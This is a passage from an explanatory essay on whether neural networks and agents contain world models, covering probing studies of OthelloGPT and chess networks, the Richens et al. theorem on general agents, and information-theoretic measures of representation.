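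This state model is learned and causal, and it seems to be emergent too, since you can't tell from a list of legal moves who owns every disc. Its simplicity was in doubt because linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, resolved this by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% at best for the colour labels. Converting between the two kinds of label means swapping the colours on every other move, which a linear function can't do. With the new labels, the researchers could also flip a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity, which left only 0.10 errors per case.

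Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network as the 2022 study. Someone who accepted only linear probes would have said in 2022 that the network had no model of the board, and in 2023 that it had an almost perfect one. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a model is absent, since the researcher may have looked for the right information in the wrong form.

### Local rules

A person following an Othello game would update the board after each move. The network can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for each move. It has only eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

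OthelloGPT seems to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to patterns of discs that make a move legal, and reports that interventions confirmed their role. The 2024 research it builds on counted 1,036 such patterns and found neurons in these layers that detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The newer paper looks for more of these neurons by fitting small decision trees, four questions deep, to each neuron's activity over 6,000 games.

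Some of the network's rules may not depend on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the board is complete, and does so more often as the game goes on. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough near the end. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors per case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that interventions succeeded mostly early in the game and in the middle layers, and suggests that late play might rest on surface statistics. The two studies don't fully agree about late interventions, but both indicate that the network has more than one way to choose a move.

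The network may use local rules to compute the state of the board, so finding such rules doesn't show that it has no state model. The rules do give us a reason to expect mistakes in unusual positions, where they may conflict or none may apply.

The newest work on this network looks for the rules of the game as well as the board, which is closer to looking for a transition model. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without a trained probe, by measuring how far the network's activity shifts between moves. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method picked out the illegal one about 68% of the time, compared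 with 50% for guessing. They did not test whether altering this activity changes the network's play, so the finding doesn't yet meet the causal condition.

### Same position, same future

A network can play legal moves most of the time without keeping track of anything. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns six squares high, a program that picks columns at random can't make an illegal move in the first six turns, because no column can be full by then. Keyon Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and it should distinguish sequences that lead to different positions.

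The Othello network trained on championship games failed this test. Cao and colleagues report that it would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not fail in this way. One likely reason is that strong players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a network that learns only from their games can't tell a bad move from an illegal one.

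This test doesn't use a probe, so nobody has to decide which functions are simple. But a network gives every move some probability, so researchers must pick a threshold above which it counts as accepting a move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that this threshold is arbitrary.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and a different group of colleagues examined a network's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to generalise when trained on a few new examples. A network that had modelled planets as bodies governed by gravity should need little further training to predict the forces on them. But their network, trained to predict orbits, failed to apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks, and seemed to rely on different rules of thumb for each task. A probe might still find the planets' positions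 inside such a network, but the network would not be using them as physics requires.

### Chess networks under attack

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking for a single illegal move. They call a chess network sound if its preferred move is legal in every position that can arise, so one counterexample shows that a network is unsound. Their most effective opponent always plays the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely. They trained 24 networks on different games and by different methods, and none was sound.

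In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest collections of games chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Yet this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a network trained in the standard way on 10 million random games. It did so in a little under 40% of games against another network, trained on 16 million human games. That rose to 86% when the games started from positions reached by 60 random moves. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. If they had relied on a record of the current position, the length of the game shouldn't have mattered so much.

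Probes could read the board from these networks, but the networks often seemed not to use it. One opponent chose moves to make the probe misread the board. Against this opponent, only 14% of the illegal moves by the network trained on 10 million random games would have been legal on the board the probe read. That board was accurate enough to rule out the other 86%, but the network played them anyway. Half of the 24 networks were also trained to make the board readable, and this made almost no difference to how often they played illegally. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of the networks.

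However, their probes read the last layer, which may have been the wrong place to look. In the Othello network, Hazineh and colleagues found that probes worked well in the last few layers but interventions there had no effect, apparently because the network had already used its representation of the board in the middle layers. The same could be true of the chess networks. That wouldn't make them sound, but they might still use an imperfect representation of the board.

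### How close a fit is enough?

No real network satisfies the equations of the 2025 definition exactly, so researchers must also decide how much error to allow. Li and colleagues note that one earlier study of language models claimed to find a world model using probes that did better than chance but were far from accurate. They think this is reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorise, though the network may still combine its model with unrelated shortcuts.

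They also allow for local world models, which work only for some inputs, and they doubt that general-purpose systems contain any other kind. On this view, a chess network could have a model of the board in ordinary games and lose it in strange ones. Someone who requires a model to work in every legal position would say that the network never had one. Which standard is better depends on what we want the model to explain. A local model may be enough to explain why a network plays well in games like those it has seen, but it gives us no reason to trust the network in unusual positions.

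## What competent behaviour proves

To find a model inside a neural network, researchers have to choose where to look and which functions to count as simple. They could avoid both choices if success alone proved that a system had a model. Conant and Ashby tried to prove this for success at a single task, but their definition counts a regulator that always pushes as a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover a transition model of the environment from the agent's choices.

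They offer this as an answer to Brooks and others who hoped to reach general intelligence without learning explicit models.

### Goals, depth and failure

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, which never changes.

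The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot will do better to look for the engineer.

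The agent follows a policy without any randomness. It may make mistakes, but only up to a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{the agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{the best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside.

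### Reading the model off the agent's choices

Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and we want to discover this number by watching an agent, without pressing the button ourselves. We give the agent a choice of two goals, both of which require it to press the button ten times. To achieve the first, the agent must start by stepping left, and the lamp must then light at most $k$ times. To achieve the second, it must start by stepping right, and the lamp must then light more than $k$ times.

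The agent can't affect how often the lamp lights, so its best option is to choose the more likely goal. Its first step shows which one it has chosen. We then repeat the offer with a higher $k$.

When $k = 6$, the lamp has a 65% chance of lighting more than six times, so a perfect agent steps right. When $k = 7$, the lamp has a 62% chance of lighting at most seven times, so the agent steps left. The agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$. With 50 presses, the agent would switch at 35, and the estimate would be 0.69. We can recover the whole transition model by doing the same for every state, action and outcome.

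An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only within limits. If $\delta = 0.5$, it can choose the less likely goal as long as that goal is at least half as likely as the other. With ten presses it might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.55 and 0.75.

Let $p$ be the true probability of the transition. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate never misses it by more than

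$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error at $n = 2$ is about 0.75. This is useless, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. A goal of depth 2 can't include even one press, since the opening step uses one sub-goal and each press uses two. At $n = 101$, which allows 50 presses, the limit is about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.01 would require the agent to handle goals more than 5,500 sub-goals deep.

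Even a poor agent can reveal a good model if it pursues long enough goals. With $\delta = 0.9$, it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the limit on the error is still about 0.07 at $n = 901$. The limit is less useful for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the limit at $n = 101$ is about 0.005, five times the event's probability, so a competent agent might not distinguish such an event from one that never happens.

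### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can't recover any transition probability from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step. Suppose the agent has one chance to light the lamp, using either of two buttons that work equally well. It can press the same button whether both work 10% of the time or 90% of the time, so we can't infer from its choice how often they work. If one button worked better, an optimal agent would press that one, but we still wouldn't know how often it worked.

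This gives a formal boundary between agents from which we can recover no model and those from which we can recover some model. The boundary depends on the goals an agent can achieve, whatever the agent is made of. The calculation for $n = 2$ shows that the model recovered just past the boundary may be useless. Its guaranteed accuracy improves gradually further past the boundary.

The theorem doesn't apply to most of our six test systems, because they don't accept a range of goals. A thermostat with a dial accepts different target temperatures, but only one at a time, so it can't be set to make the room warm, then cold, then warm again. A rat comes closer because it can learn to go to different places in turn, but the short-cut test on its own involves only one destination.

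### Experiments with imperfect agents

The theorem assumes that an agent stays below a fixed failure rate on every goal, which probably no real agent does. Richens and colleagues therefore tested their method on agents that broke this assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

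When the depth of the goals used in the questions rose from 10 to 600, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps. The longer questions probably recovered the less-trained agents' mistaken beliefs more precisely.

The agents did have beliefs to recover, because the researchers had built each one to estimate an explicit model of the transition probabilities from its training data and plan with it. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

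### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer now looks at which action the agent is more likely to take. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet the observer learns nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. With a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 presses, the limit on the error is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

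Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The original goals combine many alternatives, since a lamp can light exactly 25 times in 50 presses in more than $10^{14}$ orders. Cifuentes uses only two, a run of successes or a run of failures. If a button works 20% of the time, an optimal agent will bet on seven failures in a row over one success, but on one success over eight failures in a row. These two choices place the probability between about 0.188 and 0.203. The error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

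His most surprising extension is to agents that can't fully see the state of the environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. After its first step, the agent can wander at random, and it will eventually find the button and press it as often as necessary. It only has to get the first choice right, and for that it needs to know which outcome is more likely.

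As Cifuentes acknowledges, this result depends on defining the goals by states the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals were defined only by what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

### Competence in pieces

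Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the demand for a single failure rate across all goals in *World Models in Pieces*. They consider agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent isn't perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. We therefore can't recover an ever more accurate model from one imperfect agent of this kind by asking about ever deeper goals, because at some depth the agent will no longer meet the theorem's assumption.

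This doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which assumes a failure rate only up to a chosen depth. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof uses only a small set of the goals the theorem covers. But Lu and colleagues are right that competence is usually uneven. Completing a task on a website may depend on one step, such as logging in, and an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about pages it never needs.

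They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their limit on the error is about 0.04 at $n = 101$ and never falls below 0.03, however deep the goals are. Their algorithm also needs a reference value for the probability to check the agent against, so it is more useful for testing whether an agent understands a known environment than for learning about an unknown one.

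What an agent must know also depends on the kind of competence it has. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by two of them, which shows that agents that can adapt when their environment changes need to know what causes what. An agent that only has to achieve new goals in a fixed environment may need to know less. It could know that a falling barometer and a coming storm go together without knowing that breaking the barometer won't bring rain.

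### Is a recoverable model one that the agent has?

The noughts-and-crosses table has only one task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A larger table could list an action for every history and every goal. That table would be a policy, and the theorem applies to any policy that is competent enough. If the table met that condition, an observer could recover the transition probabilities from it.

For the button that works 70% of the time, the table might have 50 rows, one for each value of $k$ from 0 to 49. Rows 0 to 34 contain "step right", and the rest contain "step left". We can recover the probability by finding where the answers change, but each lookup uses only one row and doesn't compare it with the others. If the button wore out and worked only 40% of the time, someone would have to rewrite 15 rows separately.

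A taxi company could keep a list of the best route between every pair of addresses in a city. A cartographer might be able to draw a street map from the list, but a driver who looked up each route in it wouldn't be using a map.

Richens and colleagues would accept much of this. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, and by this definition the table has one. The theorem improves on Conant and Ashby's because a policy that always gave the same answer would fail the test. It also doesn't give an observer the freedom they have when attributing beliefs to a thermostat, since the recovered probabilities have to match the real ones.

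We can reasonably conclude that whatever produced a competent policy had information about the environment. For a trained network, that information probably came from the training data, and for a table, it may have come from the engineer who filled in the rows. But this doesn't show that the finished system contains anything that works as a model.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that even perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a network has a world model. They say that it seems unhelpful to credit a lookup table with a model of a game, and that most disputes about world models are about how systems work. Researchers often want to know whether a system that does well now will also do well on unfamiliar inputs, and its present accuracy doesn't settle that. Richens and colleagues also have to question the agent many times and compare its answers to recover a model, so a probe might not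 be able to read that model from the network's activity at any one moment.

Judging an agent's world model by its behaviour can also underestimate the model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned a good model but plan badly with it. A probe might then give a better estimate of what the agent knows than its behaviour does.

### Could such a table exist?

The philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation in a lookup table and finds each reply there. It would talk like an intelligent person, but the process that produced its replies wouldn't be intelligent.

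A common reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the strings make sense, but even those are far too many to store. A real machine that talks well must therefore use a method that needs less storage, which proponents of this reply expect to involve a model.

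Harwood, who has studied lookup tables as part of the theory of agents, argues that if a finite table has fewer rows than there are possible inputs, at least one input has no row, and the table won't give the right output for it. So a program that is smaller than the full table, but right about every input, can't just be a table. If the table does have room for every input, Harwood sees little important difference between it and a program that calculates the answers.

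This rules out pure tables, but it doesn't show what replaces them. Harwood agrees that there are mixed cases. Suppose a program has to find the last digit of a whole number and square it. It could calculate the last digit and then look up the square in a table with ten rows. It would handle infinitely many inputs and capture something important about the task, but it would still contain a table. Other systems might store a limited number of cases and treat each new case like the nearest stored one. This saves memory and works well if similar situations call for similar actions.

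The argument also assumes that the program is right about every input. Real systems usually aren't, as the chess networks show. A system that is right only about common inputs could rely partly on memorised answers.

### How compression can produce a model

A shortage of memory could lead an agent to replace a table with a model, as the theorem's questions illustrate. The environment in the experiments has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. If we ask 50 questions about each probability, the agent's first choices fill a table of 100,000 rows. A small computer could easily store this table, along with directions for getting from each state to every other. That would be enough for competence at the goals the proof uses, so we can't rule out such a table for being impossibly large, as we can Block's machine.

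Now suppose that memory is limited. The 50 rows about our button switch from "step right" to "step left" at 35, so the obvious way to save space is to store only that number. Doing this for every transition reduces 100,000 rows to 2,000 numbers. Dividing 35 by 50 gives 0.7, the probability that the button works, so the shortened table is a transition model. It also functions as one, because changing the stored 35 to 20 would change the agent's answers to 15 questions together, as if the button had become less reliable.

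In this case, compression produces a model because all the questions about one transition depend on a single number. Wentworth's repaired version of Conant and Ashby's theorem also relies on limited memory, but the regulator can store its summary in any code. To show that competence generally leads to a model, someone would have to prove that real tasks have this kind of shared structure and that evolution or training finds the compact solution.

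### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), described the problem of proving that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan. He wanted these to be separate parts that interact with the rest of the system only in limited ways, as when the search process queries the model. Nobody had proved this at the time, and another researcher had offered \$5,000 for a proof.

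Wentworth said that proofs about equivalent behaviour would get no credit, and gave Conant and Ashby's theorem as an example. He also ruled out solutions that assume the environment has no hidden states. The 2025 theorem fails both conditions, because it recovers the model from behaviour and assumes no hidden states. Cifuentes allows hidden states, but also recovers the model from behaviour and doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that contains it.

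In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a planner that would be hard to fit into this picture. It starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan to do better in the high-scoring models. Flint expected it to end up with the same plan as a system that first worked out what the world was probably like. But it would never store a model of what it believed overall, so someone who searched its memory for one wouldn't find it. It would also generally need more computation than the other system.

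Flint's other example suggests why efficiency might matter. A computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collect the most of some resource, and makes more like them. The process gradually produces better robots, but it is hard to say where its world model is. To speed it up, engineers could train the computer to predict how a design will perform, and then search for designs that it predicts will do well. The computer would then have an obvious world model. Flint suspected that this was only one way to organise information for action. He thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of his planner must keep its model separate from its planning.

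## Threshold or degree

The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies a sharp line between agents from which an observer can recover a model and agents from which nobody can, but agents just past that line are no different in practice from agents just short of it.

Having a model might be all or nothing, or it might be a matter of degree, like height. Several researchers have proposed ways to measure how much a system models, or how much it would need to model. They set the zero point of their scales differently, so they disagree about which systems have no model at all.

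### How much must a predictor remember?

Suppose we want to predict a series of coin tosses as well as anyone could. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Each group is a causal state. If the process spends a fraction $p_i$ of its time in state $i$, its statistical complexity is

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

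*Computational Mechanics* (1999) shows that a machine built from causal states is the smallest one that predicts accurately.

Past flips of a fair coin don't help predict future ones, so all pasts belong to one causal state and the complexity is 0 bits. A coin that always lands heads also needs only one state. As *Complexity analysis of the stock market* points out, the measure is zero for both extreme order and extreme disorder.

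Now suppose the coin never gives two tails in a row. After heads it is fair, and after tails the next toss must be heads. *The Elusive Present* (2015) analyses this case under the name "Golden Mean Process". A predictor has to remember only whether the last toss was heads or tails. These have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the complexity is 0.92 bits.

In another process, tails come only in runs of even length. After an odd number of tails in a row the next toss must be tails, and otherwise the coin is fair. The two states have the same probabilities as before, so *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the same 0.92 bits. But the last toss is no longer enough to identify the state. Someone who starts watching in the middle of a run of tails can't tell whether the next toss is fair or must be tails, so a predictor has to keep track of whether the number of tails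 in the run so far is odd or even.

Plain repetition can also score highly on the measure. A dial that steps through 1,000 positions in a fixed order scores almost 10 bits, because predicting its next position requires knowing where it is in the cycle.

Statistical complexity describes the process, not any particular predictor, which may remember more or less than it needs to. It measures only the information a state model would need to hold, and excludes knowledge of the process's rules. For example, if pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time regardless of what happened before, a predictor needs no memory and the complexity is zero. But an agent that knows the 70% figure has learned part of a transition model.

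### The smallest adequate world

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use this approach to design simulated environments for testing AI agents before deployment. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat that receives artificial signals from a computer. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, so they ask how small a simulation can be if no agent, however clever, could distinguish it from the full one. The smaller simulation only has to preserve the agent's interface, which is the probability of each series of outcomes given each series of actions.

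One world model always works. It records everything that has happened and uses the whole record to generate the next outcome. To shrink it, Rosas and colleagues merge two histories, $h$ and $h'$, whenever they make no difference to what could happen next:

$$P(\text{outcomes} \mid h, \text{actions}) = P(\text{outcomes} \mid h', \text{actions})$$

This must hold for every possible series of future actions and outcomes.

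Suppose a robot draws cards from a shuffled pack without replacing them, and can gather up and reshuffle the full pack at any time. Its camera shows only whether a card is red or black. A simulation that tracked the whole pack would have to allow for about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders. But the chance that the next card is red depends only on how many red and black cards are left. There can be from 0 to 26 of each, so 27 × 27 = 729 states are enough.

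Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states reduces every predictive world model to this same smallest one. A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the past provides. Two agents with the same interface could have quite different world models, but if both predicted perfectly, merging equivalent states would reduce their models to the same one.

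The smallest adequate model depends on what we want to do with it, and one that doesn't have to be predictive can be smaller still. A simulator has access to its own hidden state and an outside observer doesn't, so predicting a process can take a larger model than reproducing it, although *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats the two as equivalent. The observer may have to track exactly how likely each hidden state is, which can take infinitely many causal states even if the simulator has only two. Rosas and colleagues can compress some models further by allowing negative "probabilities", but then nobody can simulate the process by running the model from one state to the next.

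A world model with one state is at the bottom of the scale. It is adequate whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's current action, as with the button and the lamp.

### What memory adds to the senses

The two coin processes with 0.92 bits differ in whether the last toss is enough. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, offer a measure that picks up this difference. They define representation as the information about the world that a system's internal states hold beyond what its sensors provide now. If $E$ is the state of the environment, $S$ the sensor readings and $M$ the internal states, then

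$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

The first term is our uncertainty about the environment once we know the sensor readings. The second is what remains when we also know the internal states. A camera scores zero because the light on its sensor fully determines the picture it stores.

For the coins, let $E$ be whether the next toss is free or forced, and let $S$ be the last toss. When tails never repeat, $S$ determines $E$, so every predictor has an $R$ of zero. When tails come in even runs, two-thirds of the tosses are tails. After each of these, a predictor that counts the tails in the current run has one bit of information about $E$ that $S$ doesn't provide, so its $R$ is 0.67 bits.

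Marstaller and colleagues applied the measure to simulated agents doing a harder version of the task that Beer gave his agent. Blocks two or four units wide fall diagonally across a 20 × 20 grid, and the agent at the bottom must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so five of its eight possible readings don't reveal the block's size. It must also compare readings from at least two moments to tell which way the block is moving.

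The researchers ran evolution 200 times with neural networks as controllers and 200 times with networks of logic gates, which they call Markov brains. Each run lasted 10,000 generations. In 18 of their 200 runs, the Markov brains came to handle all 80 starting positions correctly, while the best neural networks handled 77. Average $R$ rose in both groups and ended higher in the Markov brains. Both kinds of controller held more information about the world two steps earlier than about its present state, which suggests that they relied on memory.

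At the end of the runs, Markov brains with more $R$ tended to do better (correlation 0.55), but $R$ and performance were not significantly correlated in the neural networks (−0.10). A high $R$ therefore doesn't guarantee success, even on a task that requires memory.

One reason may be that $R$ counts information whether or not the agent uses it well. An agent whose memory always reversed left and right would have the same $R$ as one whose memory was correct, because a consistently reversed record carries the same information. The score also depends on which facts the researchers include in $E$. Marstaller and colleagues used four, such as whether the block is large and whether it is moving right, and acknowledged that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. $R$ also leaves out information about imagined worlds, although imagination was one of Clark and Toribio's main examples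 of a task that needs representation.

### Information that a system needs

We could find out which information matters to a system by scrambling some of it and checking whether the system does worse. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, judge how well a system does by its chance of continuing to exist, which they measure by the entropy of its states after a chosen time. They use entropy because a living thing stays within a narrow range of states and a dead one decays into many.

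If we swap rocks between fields, they last about as long as before, so any correlation between a rock and its field had almost no effect on how long the rock lasted. The same goes for hurricanes moved to other warm stretches of ocean. But a bird that has hidden its food for the winter may starve if someone moves it to another forest, because its memories of the hiding places won't help it find food there.

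Kolchinsky and Wolpert then define the system's semantic information as the smallest amount of information that would keep it just as viable. In their example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. This knowledge amounts to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits are accurate but don't help the agent stay viable.

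This measure allows for a kind of error. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled its information, so the information has negative value. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately set aside whether a system has internal models. Their scores also depend on where we draw the system's boundary and how long we wait. They suggest choosing the boundary and timescale that give the highest score, which could also be a way to find agents in the physical world.

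Useless information can have a physical cost too. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider any system that a changing signal pushes around. Its state $s_t$ carries information about the present signal $x_t$, which they call memory, and some of this is also information about the next signal, $x_{t+1}$. They describe the system as computing an implicit model of its environment. When the signal changes, the average work wasted is

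$$W = k_B T \ln 2 \times \big(I(s_t; x_t) - I(s_t; x_{t+1})\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $I$ is information in bits. The bracket is the part of the memory that doesn't help with prediction, and Still and colleagues call it "nostalgia".

An ideal device copies each coin toss into its own state. If heads and tails simply alternate, its one bit of memory predicts the next toss perfectly, so it wastes no energy. If the coin never gives two tails in a row, the device holds 0.92 bits, of which 0.25 are predictive, and it wastes the equivalent of the other 0.67. With a fair coin, it wastes the equivalent of one bit at every toss, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature.

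A system with memory must predict well to be as efficient as possible, but efficiency alone doesn't require a model, because a system with no memory wastes nothing in this way either. The definition also includes a stone warming in the sun, since its temperature carries some information about the weather and therefore about future weather. The equation assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, so it doesn't cover a thermostat, whose purpose is to change the temperature it responds to.

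### Compression as evidence of a model

Regulators make the world more predictable, and Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses this as a measure. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the record $x$. We record what happens with the regulator on and with it off, and take the difference:

$$\Delta = K(x_{\text{off}}) - K(x_{\text{on}})$$

For Ruffini, a regulator contains a model if knowing its program would shorten the shortest description of the world, and he calls the number of bits saved the mutual information between the regulator and the world. He proves an upper limit on the probability of any explanation of the regulated record. This limit roughly halves for every bit by which the mutual information falls short of $\Delta$, so a large $\Delta$ is supposed to be strong evidence of a model. Nobody can compute $K$, the length of the shortest description,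 exactly, but an ordinary file compressor gives a rough upper estimate.

An ordinary home thermostat is a regulator in this sense, but it fails the internal model principle because it has no integrator to eliminate the remaining error. Ruffini credits it with a very compressed model in which heating warms the room and the weather changes slowly.

The doorstop is a problem for this argument. If random gusts leave an unsecured door open or shut with equal probability, a record of 1,000 gusts takes about 1,000 bits. With the doorstop in place, the record is "open" 1,000 times, which a very short program can print. The gap between the two description lengths is nearly 1,000 bits and grows with the number of gusts. But the mutual information can't exceed the length of the regulator's shortest description, which is tiny for a doorstop.

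Such a combination of wind and doorstop is extremely improbable by Ruffini's limit, because his calculation assumes that short programs are more likely and estimates what probably produced the regulated record alone. He uses the unregulated record only to measure how complicated the world must be. But once we have watched the door bang about, we already know that the wind is complicated, and it is no surprise that a block of wood can keep the door still. A large gap shows that the regulator works, but we need other evidence to show that it shares much structure with the world.

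### Do the rankings agree?

We can now score three systems on four measures. The systems are the doorstop, the small thermostat, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-seeking agent. The thermostat has two states, on and off, and its room alternates between 20 and 21 degrees. The agent has a memory of where the food is, and we assume it has no sensor that detects food from a distance.

| Measure | Doorstop | Thermostat | Food-seeking agent |
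|---|---|---|---|
| Information its state holds about its surroundings | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| The part its sensors don't supply ($R$) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| The part it needs in order to persist | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Compression gap over 1,000 observations | About 1,000 bits | About 0 bits | About 970 bits |

In the first three rows, the agent scores highest and nothing scores below the doorstop, but the rows differ on whether the thermostat scores above the doorstop. The thermostat's state matches the temperature, but the sensor reading already separates 20 degrees from 21, so $R$ is zero. The thermostat needs none of this information to persist, because scrambling its readings would make the room uncomfortable but wouldn't damage the thermostat. If we counted the house as the system, the score for information needed to persist could be positive in a winter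 cold enough to burst the pipes.

The doorstop scores highest in the last row. The agent's figure comes from 1,000 trials in which we record only whether it eats. If it stayed in the middle, it would eat in 60% of trials, and describing that record would take about 970 bits. The thermostat scores almost nothing because the unheated room in this example cools by exactly one degree per step, so its record is easy to describe. Ruffini warns against using records that are simple even without the regulator, and the thermostat would score higher in real weather. But the doorstop would still score 1,000 bits whatever record we chose for the thermostat.

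A slight change to the thermostat also makes its $R$ positive. McCarthy's version leaves the heater as it is unless the room is a degree too cold or too warm. If the room goes from 19 degrees to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, the sensor reads "OK" at 20 degrees both times, but the heater is on as the room warms and off as it cools. The heater's state therefore records whether the room was last too cold or too warm. The room is at 20 degrees half the time, and the heater's state then gives one bit about the previous temperature, so $R$ for that temperature is 0.5 bits. If any positive $R$ counts as a representation, one of two almost identical thermostats has a representation and the other doesn't.

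The doorstop's zeros are not entirely secure either, because they depend on our having given it only one state, which we did because we were interested in the door. A real doorstop also changes temperature as the sun warms it, which counts as having an implicit model of the weather by the standard of Still and colleagues.

### The case for a threshold

People who believe in a real threshold can reply that these scores measure the wrong thing. A single light sensor, however precise, can't tell a white card in dim light from a grey card in bright light, while a device with two crude sensors can. More detail in wet sand wouldn't make it able to misrepresent the tide, and more finely machined arms wouldn't help a governor respond to an absent engine. If constancy, error or decoupling is what makes something a representation, adding bits of information isn't enough to produce one.

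The organisation of the information also matters. If the council closes a bridge, someone with a street map crosses out one line, while someone with the taxi company's list has to rewrite every route that used the bridge. A measure that only counts bits about the city misses this difference.

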